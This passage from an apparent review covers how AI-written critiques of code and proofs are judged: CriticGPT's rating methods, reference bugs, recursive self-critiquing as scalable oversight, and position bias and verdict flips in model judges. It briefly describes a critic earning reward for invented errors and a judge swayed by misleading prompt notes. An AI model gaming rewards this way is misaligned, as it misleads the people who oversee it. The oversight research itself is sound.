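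Holmes and colleagues ran their own experiment with history exams. For each of three questions, 12 to 15 examiners ranked 60 answers by quality. On average, their rankings correlated at 0.59 with the principal examiner's, compared with 0.57 for ordinary marking. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the examiners who ranked the answers had less experience with these papers than those who marked them.

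Judges don't always compare when asked to, which may be one reason for these results. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, watched ten experienced examiners rank physical education scripts in packs of four while thinking aloud. Nine worked through nearly every question in each script. Three added up marks, despite explicit instructions not to re-mark, and one of those three never referred to the other scripts. Someone comparing two critiques could easily do the same by counting the real bugs and false alarms in each.

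*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) questions the strength of the psychological case for comparison. Supporters often cite Thurstone and another psychologist, Donald Laming. But Thurstone worked with things people could take in almost at a glance, such as handwriting samples, and Laming thought people were better at comparing than at scoring, but not good at either. A judge of two long texts has to remember one while reading the other, and may end up judging each against a private standard instead.

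If the judge is a model, the argument from severity is even weaker. A single model with a fixed prompt doesn't vary in severity as a group of raters does. If it scores everything a point too low, it does so whether it sees two critiques together or in separate calls. Severity matters again if several models share the work or someone changes the prompt partway through. Seeing both critiques together may still help a model for other reasons.

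### What a ranking leaves out

A pairwise verdict cannot show that both critiques are bad. If two critiques of the "/safedir" function miss the hole and one is better written, a judge may prefer it, and the record will look the same as if one excellent critique had narrowly beaten another. Comparing more critiques of the function doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the hole. This matters when deciding whether to show a critique to a programmer at all.

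How much better one critique is than another can also matter in training, where a critic has to do well on many programs at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three questions. Model B gives a slightly better answer to two of them, and model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the third. B wins more comparisons even though A is much more valuable. They prove that no training method that uses only win-or-loss verdicts can always find the best model. Repeating each comparison doesn't help much, because nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious typo, just as they would prefer one without the medical error, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

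Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The rater still compares the two responses, but also reports the size of the difference. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments on chatbot answers, and their annotators said that each took about 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on simple choices. This is unsurprising, since only the first model's training data included amounts, but it does show that the amounts were more than noise.

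Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that the loss can be large even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. An invented example for critiques follows the same pattern as one of theirs. A critic can write in one of three styles but can't tell in advance which style suits which program. The numbers show how useful each style would be:

| Style | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Total |
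|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

X beats Z on two of the three programs and also beats Y on two, so a method that counts wins will choose X. But Z is the most useful style overall, even though it never comes first. Zhao and colleagues prove that every method based only on preferences can miss the most useful option in this way. In the worst cases, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies available to the model, though typical losses may be much smaller.

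Even badly calibrated scores contain information that a ranking discards. Suppose two reviewers with unknown scales each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has compared the two papers, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess. Wang and Shah prove that a method that uses the scores can beat guessing, however strange the reviewers' scales are, as long as each reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. The method chooses the higher-scoring paper with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores. In one version, a gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 2/3. This works because the gap tends to be larger when the more lenient reviewer got the better paper, and in that case the higher-scoring paper is the better one. But the advantage can be tiny, and asking one person to read both papers would usually be more sensible.

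*When Less Is More* (2025) shows that when judges say how strongly they prefer one item, reducing their answers to wins and losses can make the estimated ranking more accurate. Recording only which critique won may therefore be enough for ranking critics. The case for doing so is weaker for training a critic, because some faults matter much more than others.

### How OpenAI collected comparisons for CriticGPT

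OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT is the main historical experiment on comparing critiques of code. The judges were human contractors who reported a median of five years of Python experience. The critics were models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old.

For most of the training data, a contractor inserted one or more subtle bugs into a program ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked contractors to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though it didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractor then saw four critiques of the altered program at once, three from models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions.

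The contractor answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the particular bug described?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- Overall, how good was it relative to the others?

Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a sample of the work. The form didn't name the source of each critique, but contractors could presumably recognise their own. They typically rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did. When OpenAI evaluated the finished critics, no contractor rated their own critique.

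The method combines absolute and pairwise judgment. Contractors gave each critique an overall rating, and the researchers derived preferences and Elo scores from those ratings instead of asking contractors to choose between two critiques directly. But the overall rating was relative, with 1 for the worst critique and 7 for the best, so the least bad of four poor critiques could receive a 7. The first four questions were about each critique on its own terms, although contractors could see the other three critiques while answering.

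McAleese and colleagues used ratings this way because, they write, people are more consistent within a comparison than globally. They cite *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a study of ways to rate chatbots. Smith and colleagues mention earlier research in which people were less reliable at absolute ratings, but in their own experiments no method was clearly best. Pairwise methods tended to do better when two chatbots behaved differently, for instance because of different training data, while rating one chatbot at a time did well when the two were similar and differed only slightly in quality. Two versions of the same critic might be more like the similar chatbots.

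Preferences derived from ratings may also differ from direct choices. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) compares the two across six online tasks and finds stronger evidence of a difference on the more subjective ones, such as judging taglines. The tasks had different numbers of responses, which also affects how strong the evidence is. Still, the overall quality of a critique is fairly subjective, and OpenAI didn't report what its contractors would have chosen if asked directly.

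### Win rates, coverage and false claims

OpenAI based its main win rates on naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already found. The contractors saw a description of the known bug while rating the critiques.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| People helped by CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
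| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval, but even the wider intervals would exclude 50%. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human critics' weaker performance mostly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. A preferred critique isn't necessarily useful, and in a separate experiment critiques did little to help contractors tell working competition programs from broken ones.

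The win rates also combine a strength and a weakness. CriticGPT's critiques covered more of the serious problems than human critiques did, but they contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs. To control this tradeoff, OpenAI generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest score, which was its reward plus a bonus for each passage of code it commented on. Changing the bonus moved CriticGPT's average from two comments to five, and more comments brought both better coverage and more false claims. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for people who use critiques to rate code.

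People working with CriticGPT combined coverage and accuracy better than the model alone did at any setting. They often deleted its comments, which reduced the false claims. Yet their critiques beat those of unaided people slightly less often than CriticGPT's own critiques did. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that contractors gave much credit for removing false claims.

### Reference bugs

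Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, which is the most important result for reliability. Judging critiques together should have removed the effect of some contractors being harsher than others, so the disagreement must have had other causes. Bramley points out that the method lets judges differ in severity but requires them to agree on what "better" means. One contractor may care most about a missed bug and another about a false alarm, and comparing critiques doesn't remove that difference. Contractors could also disagree about the facts, such as whether an obscure claim about a Python library was true.

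Contractors had low agreement on critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code that had received poor ratings. They agreed much more on code with inserted bugs, where they had a description of the bug, and even more when asked only whether a critique had found that bug. With the description, both raters know the bug exists, so neither penalizes a correct critique for reporting a bug they can't see themselves. The description also suggests which fault should count most.

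But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description, because inserted bugs were also more severe on average than naturally occurring ones, which may have made the better critique easier to recognise. The researchers also broke ties at random when they measured agreement, so two contractors who both thought a pair of critiques equally good had only a 50% chance of counting as agreeing. The true disagreement may therefore have been somewhat smaller than it appeared.

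OpenAI also trained critics using only comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, with no inserted bugs. These critics did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the lower agreement between raters produced a worse reward model. Lower agreement can mean that more of the verdicts are wrong. If two raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If each is right only 60% of the time, they agree 52% of the time, barely more than chance, and 40% of the verdicts used to train the reward model are wrong. The critic is then rewarded for whatever the reward model has picked up, which may be style as much as substance.

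This explanation is plausible but unproven. Many unmodified programs have no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them may teach a critic little even if the raters agree perfectly. OpenAI also measured this result with GPT-4 imitating human raters and didn't confirm it with people.

Reference bugs also have drawbacks. People choose which bugs to insert, and these differ from the bugs models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critique that misses the reference bug but finds another serious one gets no credit on the question about the reference bug, although the contractor can still credit it in the overall rating.

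Later projects ground the training signal in other ways. Yu and colleagues reward critiques for the revisions they lead to, partly because they consider human preferences between critiques expensive and of uncertain quality. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses two stages of training, aiming for critics that both tell good answers from bad ones and give helpful feedback. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) keeps the pairs but builds them from an expert critique. Its critic checks whether an answer meets each requirement in an instruction. A critique becomes the rejected one in a pair if any of its judgments differs from the expert's. The preferred critique is the same text with the mistaken parts replaced by explanations that lead to the expert's verdict, so the two differ only where their judgments do.

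## Whether a critique is easier to judge than the answer it criticises

OpenAI's contractors agreed more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug, perhaps because they no longer had to find it themselves. A critique could help a judge in a similar way. The critic had to search the whole answer for errors, but the judge can go straight to the place the critique identifies and test the reason given for why it is wrong. If checking an error takes less skill than finding it, people could judge critiques of programs that are too hard for them to review.

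Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that critiquing a critique can be easier than critiquing the answer, because the first critique has already picked out the steps that matter. They also argue that critiquing the second critique can be easier still.

### Stated faults and omitted ones

The core of the "/safedir" function, slightly simplified, is:

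```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError(path)
return open(full_path)
```

Suppose the critique is that this code lets through "/safedir_old/passwords.txt". A judge can check that without knowing anything about security. The path begins with "/safedir", so the function doesn't raise an error, and this one example is enough to show that the critique is correct.

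The critique misses a second security hole. "/safedir" might contain a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, such as a link called "/safedir/notes" that leads to the system's password file. The abspath() function doesn't follow links, so the path still begins with "/safedir" and passes the check, but open() does follow the link. To notice that the critique missed this, the judge has to know how abspath() treats links, which is the same knowledge the critic would have needed.

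CriticGPT's comment on this function mentioned links, but the fix it suggested by name, commonpath(), only compares the text of two paths. Replacing startswith() with commonpath() would close the first hole and leave the second open. A judge could correctly confirm both stated faults and still miss that the suggested fix addresses only one of them.

One example can prove that an answer has a fault, but the claim that it has no other faults covers every possible input. A critique that reports no faults claims only that none exist, so judging it takes as much work as reviewing the answer.

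Seeing two critiques together helps the judge notice some omissions. If one mentions the similar directory name and the other mentions links, the judge can see what each left out and check both points. Comparing them doesn't reveal a fault that both miss.

Some stated faults are hard to check too. McAleese and colleagues warn that bugs in real software can be spread over many lines and hard to explain. Other critiques are too vague to check because they don't point to a particular part of the answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a weak model's critiques can still help a stronger model revise its answers when they only suggest a general direction.

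### Tests with one fault at a time

The most direct recent test uses mathematical proofs. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, gpt-oss-120b, two tasks. In the first, it read a whole solution to a research-level problem and accepted or rejected it. In the second, it read the solution along with one proposed error and decided whether the error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. The gap is large, although the two figures cover different sets of items and some of the proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss.

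They then built a system around this difference. One component searches the solution for errors, first as a whole and then in smaller parts, and another checks each proposed error 16 times. The system rejects a solution if any error gets enough votes. With the vote threshold set to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, it rejected 58% of invalid research-level solutions, compared with 36% when the model voted on whole solutions. It still did better when both methods had the same computing budget, so the improvement doesn't come only from making more model calls.

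On a second benchmark, Hard2Verify, the system rejected about 85% of the invalid solutions. Further training of the checker didn't raise this figure, because the checker was already confirming nearly all the serious errors that the search found. Judging critiques more accurately doesn't reveal errors that no critique mentions. In one number theory paper, the system found a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed. A judge who checked only the claims in those twelve reviews would have missed it too.

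There is some evidence that people also benefit from being told what the fault is. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT identified a problem, a person who could see the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticized. Some contractors may also have believed false claims in the critiques.

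Developers already use the asymmetry in training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to critique proofs and score them. At first they rewarded it only for matching experts' scores, so it could get full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the errors it reported. To prevent this, they trained a second model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the scores remained equally accurate. Shao and colleagues state that checking reported errors is easier than finding them and takes fewer examples to learn, but they report no measurements of the difference.

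The instructions to the second model don't cover errors that a critique misses. If a critique reports no errors, the second model must treat its analysis of errors as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious ones. Other parts of the system have to catch these missed errors. The critic loses reward when it scores a proof too high, and the automatic labelling gives a proof full marks only if many separate critiques find no genuine error.

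A judge with a reference can check directly for what a critique omits. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the model that judges critiques of proofs has an expert's annotations, so the expert has already done the difficult work of finding the errors. The model checks whether each critique identifies the first fatal error and all the relevant minor ones, and whether it includes any false alarms.

### Recursive self-critiquing

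Wen and colleagues tested the claim on people first. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators, and used five tasks of 64 multiple-choice questions each, mostly from Chinese exams. The experiment had several levels:

1. People answered a question and explained their reasoning.
2. Someone else read two of these answers, compared them, and then answered the question. This was the critique.
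3. Another person read the question, the two answers and two critiques of them, assessed the critiques, and answered the question again. This was the critique of critiques.

At each level, people could agree with one item, both or neither, instead of simply choosing the better critique. The researchers scored only each person's final answer to the original question. The first-level critiques also compared two answers, unlike a code review, which discusses one program.

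A person at the third stage, critiquing critiques, can draw on four other pieces of work, so higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that the task is easier. Wen and colleagues counted each answer or critique as one unit of effort. A critique of critiques uses five units, including itself, so they compared it with a majority vote of five answers and with a vote among critiques that used the same total effort.

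| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of answers | Vote of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

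Accuracy rose at every step on all five tasks. A single critique, which uses three units of effort, did about as well as a vote among five answers, so comparing two answers seems an efficient use of time. The evidence for critiquing critiques is weaker. In mathematics, critiques of critiques beat the equal-effort vote among critiques by four percentage points, or two to three questions out of 64. The lead was smaller on three of the other tasks and absent on Chinese reading, and differences this small could easily be chance.

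People also became more confident at the higher levels, and they usually took no longer despite having more to read. On Chinese reading, the time per question fell from 17.8 minutes for answering to 10.3 for critiquing critiques. People may have been building on the earlier work, as the claim predicts, or partly going along with it. They weren't only going along with it, because they scored 90.6% in mathematics, while always following the majority of the earlier answers would have scored 81.3%.

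The researchers tried one more level on two tasks. Accuracy rose to 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English reading, again a few percentage points above the equal-effort votes.

Wen and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit comes from replacing absolute judgments with pairwise ones. One of the two papers they cite for this, *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, is sceptical. Their experiment can't show whether they are right, because nobody at any level judged a single answer or critique on its own.

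It is also only indirect evidence about judging critiques, because someone can get the question right without assessing the critiques well. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), programmers examined GPT-4's arguments about whether 648 competition programs worked. For each program, they looked at one argument that reached the correct verdict, and they found problems with 323 of these arguments.

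### People judging models

For the next experiment, Wen and colleagues chose harder mathematics and English questions, on which the models did better than the annotators. The same annotators read answers and critiques from the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model. The table shows how often the annotators were right.

| Task and model | Working alone | Reading answers | Reading critiques | Reading critiques of critiques |
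|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who read a model's work were more accurate than that work in ten of the twelve cases. This is encouraging, since they were worse than the models at answering the questions on their own. But most of the gain came from seeing the models' answers at all. After that, adding a level lowered accuracy in four of eight cases. With the larger model in mathematics, for example, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 65.6%. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had 64 questions, in which case each of the eight changes amounts to five questions or fewer. The results therefore give little support to adding further levels, and there were no equal-effort votes to compare them with.

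Other research on people judging a model's answers is less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both options. This group did no better overall than the other half, but did better on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. An argument against the model's answer is presumably most useful when the answer has a real fault, and a judge doesn't know in advance when it does. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

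### Models judging models

When Wen and colleagues had models do every step, critiques and higher-level critiques brought little or no improvement over the first answers in most settings. They examined two 2024 models more closely, Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, on questions each model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. On competition mathematics, Qwen's accuracy rose from 31.7% for answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at the three levels of critique. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Gemma's accuracy rose from 24.7% to 40.0% with one level of critique, then fell to 34.7% with the second. Some of the initial gains may be an artefact, because the researchers picked questions on which the models' answers had scored badly, and new attempts at such questions tend to score better anyway.

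The results depend heavily on whether the two items that the model read were right:

| Items read | Gemma2, first level | Gemma2, third level | Qwen2.5, first level | Qwen2.5, third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Qwen almost always got the question right when both items were right and almost always got it wrong when both were wrong. When just one was right, it did only slightly better than choosing between them at random. Two wrong items are the hardest case of omission, because both may lack any hint of the correct answer, and the judge then has to solve the problem unaided.

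The instructions may have contributed to the failure. The first-level prompt was to identify which person's answer was correct, which implies that one of them was, but the guidelines for human annotators explicitly allowed them to reject both. Current models are much more capable than these two, so the exact figures probably don't apply to them. The newer experiments by Nie and colleagues use a stronger model but test one level of checking instead of a chain of critiques.

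### Critiques of competition programs

OpenAI tested whether critiques help people judge difficult code. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt programming competition problems repeatedly until they had one program that passed the tests and one that failed for each problem. They gave contractors both programs, with one model-written critique of each, and asked which program was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code.

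The contractors did slightly better with the critiques, but the difference was not significant. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, so they had plenty of room to improve. McAleese and colleagues suspect the cause was an imbalance in computing effort. Producing a correct solution to problems this hard took many attempts, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs in the failing programs. They used an early critic without the search method that later improved CriticGPT, and didn't explore the effect of more computing power.

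If they are right, the experiment provides little evidence on whether stated faults are easy to check, because the critiques mostly didn't state the relevant ones. The ban on running code could also have affected the result. Running a program can show in seconds whether it fails on the input a critique names, but checking by hand may mean tracing dozens of steps. Critiques have been more helpful with easier material. In a 2022 study that Recchia and colleagues describe in *FindTheFlaws*, people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without them.

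## Position effects and random changes of verdict

Suppose a judge compares critiques A and B of the "/safedir" function, with A first, and chooses A. When shown B first, the judge chooses B, so it has picked the first critique both times. It may favour whichever critique comes first, or it may find the two close and have picked differently by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

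Position effects and random changes of verdict need different remedies. A majority vote over repeated runs reduces random variation, but if the judge favours the first slot, the vote may still go to whichever critique is there. Randomising the order prevents position effects from giving one critic an advantage over another, but it does not make individual verdicts less noisy.

Nearly all the measurements below come from judges comparing answers, not critiques, but position effects could well have the same cause in both. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models make best use of information at the beginning and end of a long prompt, and that their attention favours earlier text.

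### Three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judge models and defined a measure for each part of the problem.

*Repetition stability* measures chance variation. Researchers give the judge exactly the same prompt several times, record the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and average this share over all the prompts. For a single prompt, repetition stability is one minus the flip rate.

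*Position consistency* is the share of pairs for which the judge gives the same verdict on the two items in both orders. Choosing the first slot twice is inconsistent, and so is choosing an item in one order and a tie in the other. Two ties are consistent. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used a measure of this kind and found that most judge models of the time favoured the first slot.

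*Preference fairness* gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts:

preference fairness = (pairs favouring the second slot − pairs favouring the first slot) / all pairs

A judge that always picks the first slot scores −1, and one that always picks the second scores 1. Shi and colleagues write the formula in a longer form that simplifies to this one.

### Why close pairs suffer most

A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model describes both causes:

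P(first chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + d))

Here *g* is the quality gap, positive when the first critique is better and negative when the second is, and *d* is the judge's bias toward the first slot. If *d* is 0.5, the judge chooses the first of two equally good critiques 62% of the time. The table shows what happens when one critique is better, assuming independent runs.

| Size of quality gap | Better critique wins when first | Better critique wins when second | Inconsistent after a swap | Inconsistent if *d* were 0 |
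|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% | 45% | 52% | 49% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 42% | 39% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 10% | 9% |

The pull toward the first critique is the same in every row, but it changes the result much more when the critiques are close. The better critique usually loses when it comes second with a gap of 0.3, but nearly always wins in either position with a gap of 3. Two critiques that find the same bug and differ only in their minor remarks may well be a close pair.

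### Why an order swap is not enough

The last two columns of the table are almost the same. A judge with no pull toward either position would contradict itself on 49% of the closest pairs, so frequent inconsistency doesn't show that position affects the judge's verdicts.

For a judge with no pull, a swapped prompt is just another run. The useful comparison is therefore between how often verdicts change after a swap and how often they change when the prompt stays the same. Let p₁ be the better critique's chance of winning when it comes first, and p₂ its chance when it comes second. In a forced choice with independent runs,

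disagreement after a swap = average disagreement between identical runs + (p₁ − p₂)²

With a gap of 0.3, identical runs disagree 46% of the time on average, and the squared term adds 6 percentage points. Someone who only swapped the order would see 52% disagreement and might attribute all of it to position. Measuring the two parts separately requires repeated runs in each order.

The direction of the inconsistent verdicts shows which slot the judge favours, but only on average. Over many pairs with a gap of 0.3, this judge would choose the first slot in both orders on 38% and the second slot in both orders on 14%, whereas chance alone would produce equal shares. If the judge favoured the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, the two effects could cancel out.

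Making a judge more repeatable can also make it less consistent across the two orders. Suppose it always returned whichever verdict the formula makes more likely. With a gap of 0.3, it would choose the critique shown first in both orders, so its repetition stability would be perfect and its position consistency zero. Majority voting has a similar effect. When the better critique comes second, it has a 45% chance of winning a single vote but only a 37% chance of winning a majority of 11 votes.

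### How much of the change is chance

Shi and colleagues measured both reruns and swaps. The results below are for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, where the judge had to choose one of two answers. To measure stability, Shi and colleagues ran a sample of the prompts three times each.

Three runs make judges look more stable than they are, because at least two of three forced choices must agree. A judge that tossed a coin would have an average score of 0.75. With three runs, the chance that two identical runs disagree is about twice the difference between the score and 1. The third column gives these estimates.

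| Judge | Repetition stability | Identical runs disagree (estimate) | Verdict changes after a swap | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | about 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 6% | 38% | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% | 0.18 |

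For all six judges, swapping the order changed more verdicts than rerunning the prompt would have. Chance could explain about half of Claude 3 Haiku's changes but almost none of GPT-4o's. These models are old, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages.

GPT-4's preference fairness is almost zero, yet swapping the order changed about three times as many of its verdicts as a rerun would have. It must have favoured the first slot on some questions and the second on others, which a single value of *d* can't represent. The direction also depended on the material, and GPT-4 favoured the first slot instead (−0.13) on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second slot so strongly there (0.75) that it was consistent on only 23% of pairs.

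Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality, as the formula predicts. However, they estimated quality from the judges' own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. Inconsistent verdicts therefore made the answers look closer in quality, so some of this relationship would appear even if the real difference in quality had no effect on consistency. Answer length had very little effect on consistency.

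Other studies report only what happened after a swap. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that verdicts on 1,120 pairs of answers were inconsistent 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The paper attributes all of this inconsistency to position, but some of it may be chance. Chance alone can't explain the Llama 3 8B figure, because a judge that picked at random between A, B and a tie would be inconsistent only 67% of the time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four newer judges had to pick one of two summaries, and the same slot won in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

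A judge can also be highly repeatable and still favour one position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 16 judges on both measures. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between identical runs, at 0.992, but its position bias of 0.192 was among the highest and well above the study's 0.10 threshold for high bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges had less position bias but still had some.

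### Fifty runs of the same comparison

Three runs give little information about any particular pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each comparison 50 times, using two small OpenAI models as judges. The judges compared two good answers to each of 29 tasks and could call a tie.

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but rates varied widely across tasks. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight tasks and had a flip rate above 20% on eight others. The three coding tasks were among the less stable, with average flip rates of 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so answers that differed more in quality would probably produce fewer flips.

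A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Raising this to 95% took 11 votes on average. For the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 votes. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, not how often that verdict is right.

The study's evidence on position is harder to interpret. Yagubyan reports that the first answer, "A", won the majority on 72% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, and only the 72% differs significantly from half. But the paper also uses "A" for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini. Because the order was random on each run, any preference for one model's answers should have largely averaged out if "A" meant the first slot in the results. If it meant GPT-4o-mini's answer, the effect of position should have averaged out instead. Yagubyan acknowledges that the 72% could partly reflect GPT-4o-mini's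 preference for its own work, which fits the second reading better.

Random order also makes the flip rates harder to interpret. Yagubyan repeated the comparisons with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, at zero. Flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one task stayed at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the model provider's servers process requests. But if the order still varied between runs, even a perfectly repeatable judge that always chose the first slot would choose each answer about half the time. Ten runs in each fixed order would have distinguished these explanations.

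### Judges of code

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured position effects on software tasks. They used CodeJudgeBench, which contains 5,352 pairs in which only one item is correct. The judge has to identify the correct program, the correct repair of a faulty program, or the correct test for a program. The researchers tested two small open models on each pair in both orders, and separately ran identical prompts twice.

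| Judge and task | Accuracy, correct item first | Accuracy, correct item second | Same verdict on an identical rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, programs | 67.5% | 75.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, repairs | 74.4% | 79.8% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, tests | 58.4% | 71.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programs | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, repairs | 67.4% | 49.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, tests | 62.4% | 38.0% | 50.4% |

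Qwen3-4B favoured the second slot and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B favoured the first, even though the models come from the same family and received the same instructions. A correction that assumes every judge favours the first slot would therefore make Qwen3-4B's verdicts worse.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, position mattered more than correctness. If we treat all the program pairs as equally difficult, the formula above gives a quality gap of 0.11 and a pull of 0.34. The model's verdicts also changed on 41% of identical reruns for programs and about half for tests, so swapping the order alone would have greatly exaggerated the effect of position.

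These results are also a fairer test of whether order affects close pairs most, because CodeJudgeBench rates difficulty by how many strong judges get each pair right. When Qwen3-4B judged programs, moving the correct one from first to second raised its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on easy pairs, 7.7 on medium ones and 12.2 on hard ones. The difference was also largest on hard pairs when it judged repairs and tests. However, Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict only about 44% of the time, often because it kept writing until it ran out of space, so the accuracy figures for the two orders may cover different problems.

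Zhao and colleagues also added misleading notes to the prompt. One described the first assistant's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative. With this note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the correct program 92.6% of the time when it came first and 8.4% when it came second. The model's agreement between identical reruns rose from 59% to 86% because it almost always chose the first program.

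### Differences between criteria and languages

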